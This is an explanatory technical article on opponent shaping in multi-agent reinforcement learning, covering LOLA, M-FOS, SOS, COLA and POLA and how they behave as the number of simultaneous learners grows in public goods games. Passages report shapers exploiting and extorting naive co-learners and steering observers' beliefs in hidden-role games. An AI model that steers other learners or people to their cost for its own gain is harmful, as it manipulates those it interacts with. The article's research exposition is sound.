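# Opponent shaping among many simultaneous learners

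## What is opponent shaping, and what changes with a third learner?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error and their rewards depend on one another's behaviour. A shaper takes into account that the other agents are also learning, and chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what they learn next. The word "opponent" is a little misleading, since the other agent may equally be a partner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* suggests "co-player" as a less antagonistic term.

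Researchers developed opponent shaping for two players, and it works well in that setting. Shapers reach cooperation where ordinary learners fail to, and they can also heavily exploit ordinary learners. These results may not hold when three, ten or a thousand agents learn at once.

### Why naive learners end up defecting

A learning agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta^1$ for player 1 and $\theta^2$ for player 2. Let $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ be the total reward that player 1 can expect when the two policies meet, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Under gradient ascent, player 1 works out which small change to its own parameters would raise $V^1$ fastest, and takes a step of size $\delta$ in that direction:

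$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The calculation holds $\theta^2$ fixed. An agent that learns this way is a naive learner. It treats its co-player as a fixed part of the environment, even though the co-player is running the same calculation and will have changed $\theta^2$ by the next update.

The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who both cooperate get −1 each, and two who both defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The game repeats, so players can react to the previous round. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on this game 50 times. The learners came to defect in every situation and averaged −1.98 per round, almost the same as the −2 they would get if both always defected.

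The payoffs explain the result. Cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point, whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation always raises it by 2. So a player gains from cooperating only if it makes the co-player sufficiently more likely to cooperate later. Suppose the co-player reacts only to the last move, and let $r$ be its probability of cooperating after the player cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the player defects. Cooperating once then loses the player 1 point now and gains an expected $2r$ in the next round, which Foerster and colleagues discount by a factor of 0.96. The player gains overall if $1.92r$ exceeds 1, so $r$ must be above roughly 0.52.

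Policies with random starting values rarely react that strongly, so both gradients tend to point towards defection. This drift reinforces itself, because a co-player that nearly always defects hardly reacts to anything. The repeated game also has cooperative equilibria, but naive learners usually don't reach them. For example, tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move, has $r = 1$, and a patient player does best against it by cooperating.

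### Steering a single co-player

The same arithmetic shows how player 1 can shape what player 2 learns. Player 1's policy determines which moves raise player 2's payoff, and player 2 learns to make those moves. If player 1 reacts strongly enough to player 2's moves, player 2's gradient turns towards cooperation, and each cooperative move by player 2 is worth 2 points to player 1. A naive player 1 cannot find this benefit because it comes through a change in $\theta^2$, which naive learning treats as fixed.

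There are two main ways to bring that benefit into the calculation. Foerster and colleagues did it by differentiation, in a method named LOLA after their paper's title. A LOLA agent evaluates its return after an imagined learning step by the co-player, at $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the step that a naive learner would take. It then asks how its own parameters affect that step. This adds a shaping term to the naive update:

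$$\delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

$\eta$ is player 2's step size. The factor in brackets measures how much player 1 would gain from each change in player 2's policy. The other factor measures how player 1's policy changes the direction of player 2's learning. If either factor is zero, player 1 has nothing to gain by shaping or no way to do it.

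Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and 81% of the agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, compared with about 21% of naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than naive learners paired with each other, and the LOLA agent gained more.

However, LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, or at least an estimate of them, and it looks only one learning step ahead. It also assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (Willi, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping.

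The other approach treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a longer game, instead of differentiating through it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind, M-FOS. In each move of the longer game, the shaper chooses a policy for an entire episode of the ordinary game. The co-player then updates its own policy by whatever rule it has, and the shaper chooses again. The shaper's score is the sum of its returns over all the episodes (100 in the prisoner's dilemma experiments), so it can accept a poor episode early on if that teaches the co-player to play in a way that raises the shaper's later returns. The shaper finds a good strategy for the longer game by ordinary trial-and-error optimisation, without knowing the co-player's learning rule.

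The longer horizon makes the shaper much harsher. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its co-player −2.14, which is worse than the co-player would have done by defecting throughout. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner becomes cooperative, then alternates between outright defection and something close to extortion. Under an extortion strategy, the co-player's best reply is still to cooperate, but the extortioner keeps the larger share of the gains. The naive learner updates in steps too small to keep up with the switching. Even against a learner that could see M-FOS's next policy and work out the best reply to it, M-FOS scored −0.71.

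Two M-FOS agents, by contrast, cooperated almost fully, scoring −1.01 each. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first paired each shaper with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other shapers, because unguided learning between two shapers is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHAPER, which simplifies M-FOS for more complicated games. M-FOS uses one policy to play and another to steer. SHAPER does both with a single recurrent neural network, whose internal memory carries over from one step to the next. This memory lasts for a whole trial of many episodes. The co-player updates after each episode, while SHAPER's own parameters change only after the trial ends. In a long prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER got −0.1 per round and held its naive co-player to −2.8, which is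 close to the most one-sided outcome the game allows.

Shaping is thus a way to influence other learners, and cooperation is only one possible result. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a variant of M-FOS that was trained to maximise the average reward of all the players and steered every co-player in the test to mutual cooperation. The ordinary version, which maximises its own reward, exploited the same kinds of co-player.

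### A dilemma for three players

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) expresses the second condition in terms of total payoff, which must be strictly higher in the best joint outcome than in the equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The terminology is looser for games with more than two players. Peña and Nöldeke, in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, find surprisingly little agreement on what "cooperation" and "cooperative dilemma" should mean in such games.

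The public goods game is the most common example. Suppose three players each start with 3 units and may either keep them or put them into a common pool. The game doubles the pool and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. One player's contribution of 3 units becomes 6, so everyone receives 2. A player's payoff is then as follows.

| The player's choice | Neither co-player contributes | One co-player contributes | Both co-players contribute |
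|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contribute (cooperate) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Keep (defect) | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Keeping is better by 1 in every column, and yet all three get 6 if everybody contributes and only 3 if nobody does.

This is also an N-player prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives three conditions for one, taken from Molander. Each player's payoff must rise with the number of cooperators, whether that player cooperates or defects; defecting must give a higher payoff than cooperating, however many others cooperate; and the group's total must rise with each additional cooperator. In the table, the total is 9 with no contributors and rises to 12, 15 and 18 with one, two and three.

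The marginal per capita return, $m$, is what each player receives from one unit contributed by anyone. Here it is 2/3. The game is a dilemma because $m$ is below 1, so a contributor gets back less than it gave, and N times $m$ is 2, so the group gets back more. It helps to treat $m$ and N separately, because $m$ may or may not change as the group grows. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated them in experiments with human subjects and found that larger groups did worse when $m$ fell as the group grew.

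The distinction also matters for experiments on shaping. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) used an N-player prisoner's dilemma in which defecting adds 1 point to a player's score and each cooperating co-player adds 2, the same steps as in the table. If those steps stay the same at every group size, $m$ also stays at 2/3. Adding players then doesn't change how many points a player gives up by cooperating, but it raises each player's score when everyone cooperates.

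Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. In the table, the free-rider is the player who keeps its units and collects 7 while the other two contribute and get 4 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a group in which nobody contributes has a free-rider problem but no free-riding, because there are no contributions to benefit from. Three naive learners that all defect are in this position. If a shaper replaces one of them and gets another to contribute, the third can exploit that contribution.

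### What the third learner changes

Let player 1 be a shaper and players 2 and 3 naive learners, with the payoffs in the table. As in the two-player game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1, and each co-player's contribution raises it by 2. Player 1's policy now influences two learners at once. If player 1 gets both to contribute, it gains 4 points a round, compared with 2 for a shaper in the two-player game.

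Player 1 has to influence both co-players with the same reactions. Suppose its probability of contributing rises evenly with the number of co-players who contributed last time, from 0 if neither did to 1 if both did. This is a natural group version of tit-for-tat, but each co-player alone now changes that probability by only 0.5. Player 2 gives up 1 by contributing and gets back 0.96, so if player 3 doesn't react, player 2 learns to defect. Player 1 could be stricter and contribute only if both others did. Player 2 would then have a strong reason to contribute as long as player 3 does, but no reason if player 3 defects.

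Retaliation also becomes harder to target. Suppose players 1 and 2 contribute and player 3 free-rides, for payoffs of 4, 4 and 7. In the two-player game, player 1 could withhold cooperation and hurt only the defector. Here, if player 1 stops contributing, the payoffs become 5, 2 and 5. Player 3 loses 2 points, but so does player 2, who contributed. Player 2's next learning step will reflect that loss. Punishing player 3 alone would avoid this, but the basic public goods game has no move that affects only one chosen co-player.

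Players 2 and 3 affect each other's learning, whether or not either of them is trying to. Player 2's best policy depends on how player 3 reacts, and player 3's policy is changing too. A shaper that correctly predicts player 2's next step may still mispredict player 2's policy a few updates later, because player 3 will have changed the problem player 2 is solving. If player 3 is also a shaper, it may be steering player 2 toward a different policy.

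Finally, somebody else may do the shaping. Player 2's incentive to contribute depends roughly on the sum of the others' reactions to its contributions. If player 3's reactions alone exceed the 0.52 threshold, player 2 learns to contribute, and player 1 collects its 2 points from each contribution without reacting itself. This tempts player 1 to free-ride on the effort of getting others to contribute, as well as on the contributions themselves. Free-riding on that effort is known as second-order free-riding, and it requires a third player because with only two, nobody else can shape player 1's co-player.

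The methods can still be written down for larger groups. Foerster and colleagues present LOLA for two agents and remark that the same derivation holds for any number, and Lu and colleagues define their longer game over a game with $n$ agents. Both papers tested their methods on pairs, as did Khan and colleagues. When Souly and colleagues trained shapers in groups of three to five in 2023, they wrote that opponent shaping had until then been limited to two-player games. Pairs remained common afterwards. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended the idea to large language models, and its main experiments again matched one shaper with one naive learner. Direct evidence on larger groups is therefore recent and limited, so much of what we can say about them has to come from the structure of the games and from older work on collective action.

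## How are gradient-based shaping rules written for N players?

In the N-player version of LOLA, the shaping term is a sum with a separate contribution from each co-player. Much of what gradient-based shaping can and cannot do in a group follows from this form.

### The N-player LOLA update

Write $\nabla_j$ for the gradient with respect to player $j$'s parameters $\theta^j$, and $\theta^{-i}$ for the parameters of everyone except player $i$. Player $i$ predicts that each co-player $j$ will take one naive learning step:

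$$\Delta\theta^j = \eta\,\nabla_j V^j(\theta)$$

It then looks for the $\theta^i$ that maximises its own return after all those steps, $V^i(\theta^i,\theta^{-i}+\Delta\theta^{-i})$. If the steps are small, a first-order expansion gives

$$V^i(\theta) + \eta\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_j V^i\right)^{\top}\nabla_j V^j$$

Each product in the sum is positive if the change that $j$ wants to make also helps $i$, and negative if it hurts $i$. Player $i$ now differentiates with respect to $\theta^i$. Both factors depend on $\theta^i$, so the product rule gives two sums:

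$$\nabla_i V^i \;+\; \eta\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_i\nabla_j V^i\right)\nabla_j V^j \;+\; \eta\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_i\nabla_j V^j\right)\nabla_j V^i$$

The first term is the naive gradient. The middle sum corrects it for the co-players' upcoming policy updates, but treats those updates as given. The last sum is the shaping term. For each co-player $j$, it contains the same two factors as the two-player rule: $\nabla_j V^i$, what $i$ gains from a change in $j$'s policy, and $\nabla_i\nabla_j V^j$, how $i$'s policy redirects $j$'s learning. Foerster and colleagues dropped the middle sum from their two-player rule because they were interested in the shaping.

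The N−1 parts of the shaping term all act on the same $\theta^i$, so they can cancel. A change in $\theta^i$ that makes player 2 more likely to contribute may make player 3 less likely to, and the update follows whichever effect benefits player $i$ more.

### Influence that passes through a third player

In this calculation, each co-player's predicted step depends on everyone's current parameters. Players $j$ and $k$ both respond to player $i$, but $k$ does not respond to the resulting change in $j$. The rule therefore misses any influence that passes from $i$ to $j$ to $k$ and returns to $i$ through $k$'s behaviour.

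Three players in a ring show how much this can matter. Suppose player 1's policy affects player 2's return, player 2's affects player 3's, and player 3's affects player 1's, with no other effects between players. Player 1 can influence what player 2 learns, but player 2's policy makes no difference to player 1's return, so $\nabla_2 V^1$ is zero. Player 3's policy does matter to player 1, but player 1 has no direct influence on what player 3 learns, so $\nabla_1\nabla_3 V^3$ is zero. Player 1's shaping term is exactly zero. If player 1 looked two learning steps ahead, it would find the term

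$$\eta^2\left(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2\right)\left(\nabla_2\nabla_3 V^3\right)\nabla_3 V^1$$

which can be positive or negative. Terms of this kind are of order $\eta^2$, so over a single update they are usually small beside the direct ones. Over hundreds of updates they need not be. A shaper in a group of N has (N−1)(N−2) such chains through two different co-players, which is none in a pair, 2 in a group of three and 72 in a group of ten.

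### LookAhead, LOLA and SOS in matrix form

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, put the N-player rule into a compact form. They work with losses, $L^i=-V^i$, which the players minimise, and give everyone the same step size $\alpha$. Stacking each player's gradient of its own loss gives the simultaneous gradient:

$$\xi = \left(\nabla_1 L^1,\dots,\nabla_N L^N\right)^{\top}$$

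Naive learners all follow $-\xi$. The derivative of $\xi$ is the game's Hessian $H$, a matrix of N by N blocks in which row $i$, column $j$ holds $\nabla_i\nabla_j L^i$. The diagonal blocks describe how a player's gradient changes with its own parameters, and the off-diagonal blocks how it changes with somebody else's. Let $H_o$ be $H$ with the diagonal blocks set to zero, and let $\chi$ be the stacked shaping terms, $\chi_i=\sum_{j\neq i}(\nabla_i\nabla_j L^j)\nabla_j L^i$. Then

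$$\text{LookAhead} = (I-\alpha H_o)\,\xi \qquad\qquad \text{LOLA} = (I-\alpha H_o)\,\xi-\alpha\chi$$

LookAhead, which Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010, keeps the correction for the co-players' next moves and leaves out the attempt to influence them. (LOLA here includes the middle sum that Foerster and colleagues dropped.)

The shaping term can do harm. At a fixed point of the game $\xi$ is zero, so naive learners and LookAhead agents stay there, but LOLA agents generally move away because $\chi$ need not be zero. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two riders on a tandem face opposite ways, with losses $L^1=(x+y)^2-2x$ and $L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$. Both want their efforts to cancel out, but each would rather pedal forwards. Naive learners settle where $x+y=1$. Each LOLA agent pushes harder, expecting the other to yield, and with $\alpha=0.1$ they end up at $x+y=4/3$, with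 an average loss of 4/9 instead of 0.

Letcher and colleagues ran this game with two players. Adding a third rider to the same formulas makes the problem much worse. Each LOLA agent now tries to shape several others at once, while they try to shape it. With $\alpha$ still at 0.1, three naive learners again settle at a total effort of 1, for an average loss of 1/3, while three LOLA agents settle at a total of 3, for an average loss of 7. With four LOLA agents, the total effort grows without limit.

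Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, keeps the shaping term but scales it by a number $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$\xi_p = (I-\alpha H_o)\,\xi - p\,\alpha\chi$$

The rule is LookAhead at $p=0$ and LOLA at $p=1$. At every step, the algorithm sets $p$ to the smaller of two values, which it computes using constants $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The symbol $\xi_0$ denotes the LookAhead direction.

- $p_1$ is 1 unless the shaping term works against LookAhead, that is, unless $\langle\alpha\chi,\xi_0\rangle$ is positive. In that case $p_1=\min\{1,\;a\|\xi_0\|^2/\langle\alpha\chi,\xi_0\rangle\}$, which stops shaping from reversing the overall direction.
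- $p_2$ is 1 unless the players are close to a fixed point, with $\|\xi\|<b$. In that case $p_2=\|\xi\|^2$, so shaping fades out as they arrive.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA, while LookAhead agents mostly defected. In the tandem game, SOS reached an average loss of 0.

### What the theorems cover

Letcher and colleagues prove their convergence results for any number of players. A stable fixed point is a point where $\xi=0$ and $H$ is positive semi-definite, meaning that $u^{\top}Hu\geq 0$ for every direction $u$. It is roughly the multi-player counterpart of the bottom of a valley. A strict saddle is a fixed point at which $H$ has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, so that some direction leads away from it. For a small enough $\alpha$, they show the following:

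- LookAhead and SOS both converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it.
- If SOS converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the game.
- From a random start near a strict saddle, SOS and LookAhead almost surely do not converge to it.

The losses need not be convex, but they must be three times continuously differentiable, and $H$ must be invertible at the fixed point. Letcher and colleagues consider the smoothness condition mild and say that convergence proofs of this kind require invertibility. But in the tandem game every entry of $H$ is 2, so $H$ is not invertible and the local theorem does not strictly apply to the paper's own example, although SOS converged there in every run. The invertibility condition usually fails for neural networks too, because many different parameter settings give the same policy.

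The results are also local, and they don't establish whether a fixed point is a good one. LookAhead has the same guarantees as SOS, yet players using it still mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Because $p$ shrinks to zero near a fixed point, SOS behaves like LookAhead there, though it can still affect which fixed point the players reach. The theorems don't show whether SOS steers larger groups towards better outcomes, and the paper's experiments all used two players, so this remains an empirical question.

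Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split the same Hessian in another way, which helps explain why learning in groups may fail to converge. Any $H$ is the sum of a symmetric part $S=\tfrac12(H+H^{\top})$ and an antisymmetric part $A=\tfrac12(H-H^{\top})$, and most games have both. If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, in which the players are in effect descending a single shared function, so gradient descent converges. If $S$ is zero everywhere, the paper calls the game Hamiltonian, and naive learners circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

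For two players with simple payoffs, the Hamiltonian games are the zero-sum games. With more players, calling a game zero-sum conveys very little because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, adding one dummy player who absorbs everyone's gains and losses makes any game zero-sum. The division into $S$ and $A$ still works, but it concerns only convergence. The tandem game is a potential game, yet LOLA does worse in it than naive learning.

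### What a shaper must know, and what it must compute

To calculate the exact shaping term, player $i$ needs to know each co-player's current parameters, reward function, learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues relax the first requirement by estimating a co-player's policy from its observed actions. Player $i$ still needs the other three, since their estimate of $\nabla_i\nabla_j V^j$ from sampled play multiplies $j$'s rewards by terms from both players' policies. With N players, player $i$ needs a model of each of its N−1 co-players and must keep them all up to date while everyone learns.

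SOS requires more information because its $p$ depends on inner products over the stacked vectors of all the players. Computing it takes every player's shaping term, which is easy if one program trains the whole group, but independent agents could hardly do it. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, used a variant from Letcher's thesis in which each player computes its own $p$, and reports that the convergence guarantees still hold.

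The game Hessian has N(N−1) off-diagonal blocks. If every policy has $d$ parameters, each block has $d^2$ entries, which is far too many to store for a neural network. Shapers don't need to store them, because the shaping term is the gradient of a single number, $\eta\sum_j(\nabla_j V^i)^{\top}\nabla_j V^j$, with $\nabla_j V^i$ held constant. Standard software can compute this gradient by differentiating through the co-players' gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues use the same technique to limit their own method's extra computation to two backward passes. A LOLA shaper still has to differentiate N−1 returns, so the computation grows in proportion to N for one shaper and N² for N independent shapers.

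Sampling often takes the larger share of the computation. POLA, which the next subsection describes, runs an inner loop for each co-player within every step of an outer loop. It simulates a new batch of play at each inner step and another at each outer step. With $M$ outer steps and $K$ inner steps, one agent's update takes $M\left((N-1)K+1\right)$ batches. The last column of the table uses $M=100$ and $K=1$ as an example.

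| Players (N) | Co-players to model, per shaper | Off-diagonal blocks in the game | Chains through two co-players, per shaper | POLA batches per update, per shaper |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 500 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 72 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | 9,702 | 10,000 |

### COLA and POLA

LOLA assumes that every co-player is naive. Higher-order versions change this assumption. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes that its co-player is second-order, and so on. If this sequence converges, two agents at the limit predict each other correctly, but *COLA* proves that it may not converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each level.

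COLA (Consistent LOLA) therefore skips the sequence and looks directly for update rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are correct about each other. In terms of losses, the two conditions are

$$f_1=-\alpha\nabla_1 L^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2)\qquad\qquad f_2=-\alpha\nabla_2 L^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2)$$

Two neural networks represent $f_1$ and $f_2$, and training reduces the gap between the two sides of each equation. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the squared gap was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA and nearly zero for COLA. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same step size, COLA agents learned a noisy variant of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff. At a step size of 0.03 they defected, as did the agents trained with every other method in the comparison.

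*COLA* proves that consistent update rules can also drive players away from stable fixed points. This refutes a common explanation of LOLA's overconfident pushing, which blamed its false assumptions about the co-player. The paper covers only two players and leaves larger groups to future work. The equations extend easily to N players, and the extended version would capture some of the chains of influence that LOLA misses, because player 3's predicted step would depend on player 2's. Training would be harder, since each of the N networks would need the parameters of all N players as input.

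POLA (proximal LOLA) addresses a different fault, which is that LOLA's result depends on how the policy is parameterised. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Two networks that play identically can have quite different policies after one LOLA update, because a parameter step of a given length can change behaviour a lot or a little. When Zhao and colleagues replaced LOLA's table of five probabilities with a neural network, LOLA often learned to defect in the same prisoner's dilemma. This dependence is a particular problem for an agent that has to infer a co-player's policy from the co-player's actions, because the inferred policy may match the behaviour perfectly and still lead to the wrong update.

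POLA measures the size of a step by how much the agent's behaviour changes. The agent minimises its loss plus a penalty for moving away from its current policy, and predicts that the co-player will do the same. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ideal version gives the same new policy however the old one is parameterised, provided each minimisation has a single solution. Solving it exactly is usually intractable, so they approximate it with repeated gradient steps. Agents trained with this approximation cooperated much more reliably than LOLA agents in a prisoner's dilemma where policies could use the entire history of play. They also did so in the coin game, where each of two agents on a small grid can gain at the other's expense by taking its coins. The POLA agents defected against a co-player that always defected, so their cooperation was conditional.

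POLA has the most fully developed N-player algorithm of the methods in this line, but it appears only in an appendix, and Zhao and colleagues leave testing it to future work. The algorithm predicts each co-player's update while holding all the other co-players at their original policies. With more inner steps, the agent predicts each co-player's learning further ahead, but the predictions still leave out how co-players respond to one another, so the algorithm would still fail on the ring of three.

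Two later methods change what the agent shapes. One, from *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), adds a multiple of the co-player's loss to each agent's own loss. The agents learn this multiple, which acts as a degree of goodwill. The paper defines its games for $n$ players but restricts the method to two and assumes full access to the co-player's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

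Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, apply shaping to more than two players in games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where an agent may want its allies to work out its role and its adversaries to get it wrong. The shaper predicts how each observer will revise its beliefs after seeing the shaper's actions, differentiates through those revisions, and sums the results over the observers. Sane and colleagues report that this method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier belief-manipulation method, with the largest gains where agents had both allies and adversaries.

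This is shaping in a looser sense than LOLA's. The method changes an observer's belief about one agent's role. That belief updates by a known formula (Bayes' rule) and has far fewer dimensions than a neural network's parameters, so the method needs less computation. It also needs no second derivatives of a co-player's return. Its success with several observers is therefore weak evidence that LOLA, SOS, COLA or POLA would work with several learners. Advantage Alignment also avoids second derivatives, but it does shape the co-players' policies.

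### A public goods game with nothing to shape

All these rules depend on $\nabla_i\nabla_j V^j$, the effect of player $i$'s policy on player $j$'s learning gradient, and this term is zero in the simplest public goods game.

Take the three-player public goods game from before. Let the players meet only once, and let $p_i$ be the probability that player $i$ contributes. Player 1's expected payoff is

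$$V^1 = 3 - p_1 + 2p_2 + 2p_3$$

and the others' payoffs have the same form. Player 1 gains 2 points if player 2 goes from never contributing to always contributing, so $\nabla_2 V^1=2$. It has every reason to want to influence player 2. But player 2's own gradient is $\nabla_2 V^2=-1$, whatever players 1 and 3 do. Differentiating that constant with respect to $p_1$ gives zero, and the same goes for player 3. Player 1's shaping term is

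$$\eta\,(0\times 2 + 0\times 2) = 0$$

The LOLA update is then the same as the naive update, and all three players learn to keep their units. Writing the probabilities as outputs of a neural network doesn't help, because player 2's gradient would still depend only on player 2's parameters. Looking further ahead doesn't help either, because every derivative linking one player to another is zero. SOS has no shaping term to scale, and POLA predicts the same response from the co-players whatever the agent does. The players converge without difficulty because this is a potential game, in which they jointly descend the total of their contributions.

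In any one-shot linear public goods game, the shaping term is zero for every N and every marginal return $m$, because contributing a unit lowers a player's payoff by $1-m$ regardless of what the others do. This result depends on linearity. If the three players also received a bonus $B$ when they all contributed, player 2's gradient would be $-1+Bp_1p_3$, and player 1 could raise it by contributing more often.

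In the linear game, the missing link has to come from memory. Suppose that the three players meet twice, with second-round payoffs multiplied by 0.96. In the second round, player $i$ contributes with probability 0 if neither co-player contributed in the first, $r_i/2$ if one did and $r_i$ if both did. A first-round contribution by player 2 now raises each co-player's chance of contributing later, and player 2's gradient with respect to its first-round probability becomes

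$$-1 + 0.96\,(r_1+r_3)$$

This does depend on player 1's policy, through $r_1$. Suppose all the $r_i$ start at zero and everyone contributes half the time in the first round. A naive player 1 considers only the extra contributions it would make in the second round by reacting, so its gradient for $r_1$ is −0.48. The shaping term adds $0.96\times 2\,\eta$ for each co-player, or $3.84\,\eta$ in all. If $\eta$ is above 0.125, the shaper learns to reciprocate, while a naive learner does not. Shaping in a linear public goods game therefore requires repeated play and policies that respond to the others' earlier actions.

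## How much can one shaper influence each co-player as the group grows?

A shaper has less influence on each co-player as the group grows, because it must use the same reactions to influence all of them. In *Social Dilemmas*, a review of experiments with human subjects, Dawes (1980) wrote that each player in a repeated two-person dilemma can try to shape the other's behaviour through rewards and punishments. With three or four players he judged the effect "clearly diluted", and in larger groups he thought it impossible to steer one particular person in this way. Dawes didn't calculate how fast the effect weakens, but we can do so with a simple model.

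### A lone shaper in a repeated public goods game

This model is illustrative, and its thresholds depend on the numbers chosen. $N$ players repeat a public goods game in which contributing takes 1 from the contributor's payoff and adds $m$ to every player's, including the contributor's. One player, the shaper, contributes with probability $s$ times the share of its co-players who contributed in the last round. The co-players are naive learners whose policies don't condition on earlier play. The weight on the next round's payoff is $\delta$.

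Suppose one co-player contributes in a round where it would otherwise have kept its unit. It loses $1-m$ straight away, whatever the others do. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, prove that the loss is still independent of the others' choices if players differ in how much they contribute and how productive their contributions are. In the next round, the shaper's probability of contributing is higher by $s/(N-1)$, and its contribution is worth $m$ to the co-player. The co-player's overall gain is therefore

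$$-(1-m)+\frac{\delta s m}{N-1}$$

When $m=0.6$, $\delta=0.9$ and $s=1$, contributing lowers a co-player's payoff by 0.40 before the shaper reacts. In a pair, the shaper's reaction raises it by 0.54, so the co-player learns to contribute. With three players, the reaction raises each co-player's payoff by only 0.27, and both learn to defect. More patience wouldn't help, since $\delta$ would have to exceed 1.33. In a milder dilemma with $m=0.9$, a lone shaper is enough in groups of up to nine.

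With $s=1$, the shaper plays proportional tit-for-tat. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) prove in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* that, over an infinitely repeated game, a player using this rule gets exactly the average payoff of its co-players, whatever they do and however many there are. So the shaper can avoid being exploited even when it has far too little influence to make cooperation worthwhile for its co-players. In the three-player example, the co-players defect, the shaper stops contributing too, and everyone gets zero.

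Extortion weakens in a similar way. Hilbe and colleagues show that in a larger group, cooperating is the others' best *collective* reply to an extortioner, but this is of little use to a shaper whose co-players each learn from their own payoffs. The extortioner's maximum advantage also shrinks. Their formula implies that with $m=0.6$, a lone extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff can be at most six times its co-players' average gain in a group of three, and 1.23 times in a group of ten. These bounds assume no discounting. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) derives the minimum discount factors for such control, which also depend on group size.

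Several shapers can add their reactions together. If $k$ of a player's $N-1$ co-players are shapers of this kind, the second term in the formula becomes $\delta s m k/(N-1)$. Contributing then benefits the player once $k/(N-1)$ exceeds 0.40/0.54, or about 74%, whatever the group size. That takes three shapers among four co-players, or eight among ten.

That calculation counts only the shapers' first reaction. They also react to one another, so a single contribution keeps raising their contributions in later rounds. Adding up the whole discounted series lowers the required share to about $(1-m)/\delta s$ in large groups, or 44%. Five shapers among ten co-players are then enough, though a player with four co-players still needs three. Under either calculation, the number of shapers has to grow roughly in proportion to the group.

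### Influence on each co-player and the total return

Weaker influence on each co-player doesn't necessarily make shaping less valuable to the shaper. If the shaper raises $s$ from zero by a small amount, each co-player's gradient rises by $\delta m/(N-1)$ times that amount. The co-player's contribution probability then moves by $\eta$, its step size, times the change in the gradient. Each extra contribution is worth $m$ to the shaper, which has N−1 co-players, so the total return per unit of $s$ is

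$$\eta\,(N-1)\times\frac{\delta m}{N-1}\times m=\eta\delta m^2$$

With $m$ fixed, a gradient-based shaper's potential gain from reciprocating does not depend on group size. It has as much to gain in a group of 100 as in a pair, because it gets a smaller benefit from each co-player but has more co-players.

In the group of three, the shaper's reactions reduce what each co-player loses by contributing from 0.40 to 0.13. Contributing is still a loss, so both co-players still learn to defect, but more slowly. The shaper's return comes entirely from that delay.

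The result also depends on keeping $m$ fixed. In many public goods, a larger group means a smaller share for each member. If the multiplier $r=Nm$ stays fixed instead, $m$ is $r/N$ and the total return becomes

$$\frac{\eta\delta r^2}{N^2}$$

The shaper's influence on each co-player falls with the square of the group size because the shaper's contribution is now worth less to each co-player, and each co-player's is worth less to the shaper. The table's influence columns use $s = 1$, and both versions start from the same two-player game.

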